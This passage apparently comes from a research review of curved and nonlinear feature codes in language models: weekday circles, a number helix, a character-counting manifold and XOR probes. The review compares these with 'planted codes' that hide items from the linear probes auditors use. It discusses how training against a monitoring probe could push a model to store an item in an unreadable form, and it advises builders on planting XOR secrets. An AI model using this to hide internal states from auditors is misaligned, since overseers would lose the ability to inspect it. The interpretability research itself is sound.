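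Steering is more difficult because moving one day later means rotating by about 51°, so each starting day needs a different vector. Engels and colleagues call their features linear because they lie in a small linear subspace, and nonlinear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. By the definitions used for planted codes, the days are not hidden from linear tools, but an auditor needs more than one direction to describe them.

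The team found few other interpretable features of this kind. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them. They searched using two-dimensional views, so they could easily have overlooked more complicated shapes.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activations for a number a as a weighted combination of a itself and the pairs

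cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With a single value of T, this is an ordinary helix, which circles round while moving along a line. In a test of the helix, GPT-J was given a problem with the wrong first number, and the activations on that number were then replaced with the helix's prediction for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for copying the real activations. The increase was 6.83 for circles without the line, 6.13 for a standard statistical compression to nine dimensions, and 3.09 for a polynomial.

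The helix makes more properties linearly readable than a plain number line does. Even and odd numbers alternate along a line, so a threshold can hardly separate them, but the helix has a coordinate, cos(2πa/2), that is +1 when the number a is even and −1 when it is odd.

A plain number line would also be an onion code for the two digits, since it represents 73 as 7 at one scale and 3 at a tenth of that scale. The models contain such a line, but they also contain a circle with T = 10, from which a linear probe can read the last digit. Here, ordinary training added a linear copy of the last digit that someone building an onion code would have to remove.

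Kantamneni and Tegmark think the models may use something besides the helix to store numbers for division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, because the helix worked less well than the statistical compression on these tasks.

### Counting characters along a curve

When text has a fixed line width, a language model must predict where each line will end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model tracks how many characters the current line contains. A linear regression on the activations after the first layer predicts this count with an R² of 0.985.

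The model stores the count along a twisting curve rather than a straight line, although a scalar code would also explain this score. The curve is formed by the average activations for counts from 1 to 150, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. When the team replaced the activations in these six dimensions with the average for another count, the model's predictions of line breaks changed accordingly. Success with a linear probe is therefore weak evidence of a scalar code.

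The curve is a compromise between giving every count its own dimension, which would use too much space, and placing all counts on a single line, which would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart. Curves also help the model compare two counts. Attention heads rotate the curve for the current position so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a certain offset, which makes the attention score high when that many characters remain. The memory addresses on a parabola in Percepta's compiled transformer serve a similar purpose, but here the model learned the curve on its own during training.

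For the final decision, the model stores the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so whether the word fits is linearly readable. The intermediate computation uses curves, but a weighted sum is enough at the start and end.

Ten dictionary features cover the counting curve, each active over a range of counts. An auditor can find the curve through these features but may not recognise it from their labels. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that open models have similar features and that automatic labels often miss the features' role in counting.

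### Is the weekday circle really a circle?

Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday on the circle and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. This suggested that the points between two days represent times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B.

They found the same small shifts, but phrases that have nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

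When Gupta and colleagues moved an early layer's activations at a steady pace around the circle of weekdays, the model's predictions barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. An auditor who fits a smooth curve through a few points may therefore infer a continuous code that the model doesn't have.

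Their experiment on uncertainty is more relevant to radial codes. They wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly each sentence favoured one day. As the sentences became less certain, the activations stayed near one of the two days' directions but moved towards the centre. For pairs two days apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43, and across all the pairs it fell by 21% to 27%.

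This is the closest natural counterpart to a planted radial code in these studies. In an idealised version, the seven days are equally common, and certain sentences have radius 0.56 while uncertain ones have radius 0.43. Both groups then have the same average, and no direction in the plane distinguishes them with an AUC above about 0.53, but the radius separates them perfectly.

The real case falls short of that in several ways. The experiment did not change the radius and check what the model did, so the model may not use it. Words such as "usually" and "sometimes" probably leave linear traces of uncertainty outside the plane. A radial code also needs a fixed centre, but Gupta and colleagues found that in ordinary web text the context shifts all seven days together. Before they corrected for this, activations for the same day were typically scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, much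 more than the drop of 0.13 that marks uncertainty. This comparison is rough because they measured the scatter on the weekday itself and the uncertainty at the end of the sentence.

Other findings link radius to strength. Engels and colleagues describe the distance from the centre of their circles as an intensity, so the whole feature looks like a cone. Gurnee and colleagues treat the length of the activations within the counting subspace as the model's confidence in its count. If models often encode confidence this way, radial codes may be common, even if they rarely represent the value the model is confident about.

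### Exclusive ors that a linear probe can read

A conjunctive code such as an XOR hides an item only if the network does not also store the XOR's result along a direction of its own. Language models often seem to store it that way. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) took statements about where cities are, half of them negated, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front. A linear probe on LLaMA-2-13B could tell almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of two features, "Alice" at the start or the word "not". The model has no obvious use for this combination.

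When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe no longer beat 75%, the accuracy a linear classifier can get on any balanced XOR. So the extra accuracy came from training and not just from passing the inputs through a large network.

The dispute is about how generally language models make the XOR of two features linearly readable, and why. One commenter tried a similar test on product reviews with a different model. Linear probes for the name and the sentiment were each more than 90% accurate, but the probe for their XOR reached at most 75%. Another commenter reported that XOR probes on Pythia-70m exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer and at one point in training. These results suggest that some models make some XORs readable, but they don't support the claim that language models do this for every pair of features.

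One proposed explanation is interference. If the same attention heads help to compute two features, the representation of one will differ slightly when the other is present, and a probe can add up these small differences. Another explanation is that models compute many combinations early on because some will be useful later. The first explanation predicts a weak signal, which fits Marks's observation that the XOR appeared only in directions with little variance.

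*Compressed Computation* (2025) gives a worked example in a small network trained to compute ANDs. A linear probe can read both a feature *a* and its XOR with another feature *b* from the neurons, but going by the published weights, the XOR probe needs weights about 2.4 times as large overall. Ordinary training penalises large probe weights, so it tends to favour *a*. Without that preference, a probe for *a* trained only on examples without *b* could just as well learn "*a* XOR *b*", which gives the opposite answer whenever *b* is present. The preference may be why probes often work on new data even when XORs are readable.

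The Othello model is a counterexample. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that linear probes for disc colour had high error rates, even though colour is the XOR of two linearly readable features. This makes colour the nearest natural case of a conjunctive code, but the evidence shows only that the model uses ownership, not that it uses colour.

When a builder plants a secret in a language model as an XOR, the model may also learn an unintended linear copy of it. A heavily regularised probe could miss this copy, so the builder should also try a lightly regularised one and test it on held-out data.

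### Why linear codes should be more common

The next layer can use a linearly encoded item directly, while a nonlinear code needs a matching encoder and decoder. Elhage and colleagues' argument against packed digits therefore also applies to other nonlinear codes, though less strongly to radial ones.

Wide layers also have room for many features. The quadratic growth in required dimensions that Garg and colleagues found applies to a linear decoder that must never fail. Vompa proves that if the decoder may fail occasionally, the required dimensions grow only in proportion to the number of active features. With 100,000 random feature directions and no noise, Vompa's bound implies that 4,096 dimensions are enough for thresholds to identify about 30 equally strong active features with a 99% chance of no errors. The bound is conservative, so the true capacity is probably higher.

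Ordinary training also does not push a model to remove a redundant linear copy that does no harm. For example, a linear copy of sentiment survived alongside the planted ring.

### What could favour nonlinear codes

The strongest argument on the other side, from Csordás and colleagues, is that a language model may have to represent an enormous number of features in a comparatively small residual stream, so it could face the same pressure to compress them as a narrow GRU. The compressed sorting model that switched from a one-hot code to a numerical one is another small example of compression changing how a model encodes information.

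Crowding can also hide features that each have their own direction. Vompa notes that transformers can in principle implement decoders that estimate the active features, subtract them and refine the estimate. A model that did this could pack features too densely for a linear probe or a standard SAE to read.

Recurrence helped produce the onion code because the GRU's own outputs were fed back as inputs. Language models also receive their own outputs, but a transformer can use attention to look back at every earlier token, so it has less need to store a whole list in one place. Onion codes seem more likely in state-space models, but the comparison of Mamba with Pythia did not examine the right place to find them.

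Pressure from monitoring is different because it acts directly on readability. If developers penalised a model whenever a linear probe detected some item, the model could lower the penalty by storing the item in a form the probe can't read. The small classifiers show this is possible even when nobody prescribes a shape. It is less clear whether a large transformer would do the same, since it could also drop the item or move it to a layer the probe doesn't monitor.

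On balance, the evidence favours linear codes in wide transformers, often with several directions per item. Nonlinear codes are more plausible in small recurrent states and in models that developers have trained against their own probes. However, the studies of curved features are not representative, because most started from linear tools or from shapes that researchers already expected.

### Planted codes and their nearest natural cases

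| Planted code | Nearest natural case | Can a linear probe read it? | Does the network use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar code | The line inside the number helix | Yes | Yes, but the circles matter more |
| Radial code, with distance from a centre | Smaller weekday radius in uncertain sentences | Barely within the plane; untested outside it | Untested |
| Two unrelated features on one axis, as sign and size | None known | – | – |
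| Distance from a helix | None known; on the number helix, position along the curve gives the value | – | – |
| Onion code | Lists of symbols in narrow GRUs; none known in transformers | No, except probably the first symbol | Yes |
| Exclusive or of two features | Disc colour in the Othello model | No | No evidence that it does |
| "Lockers" selected by other features | None known | – | – |
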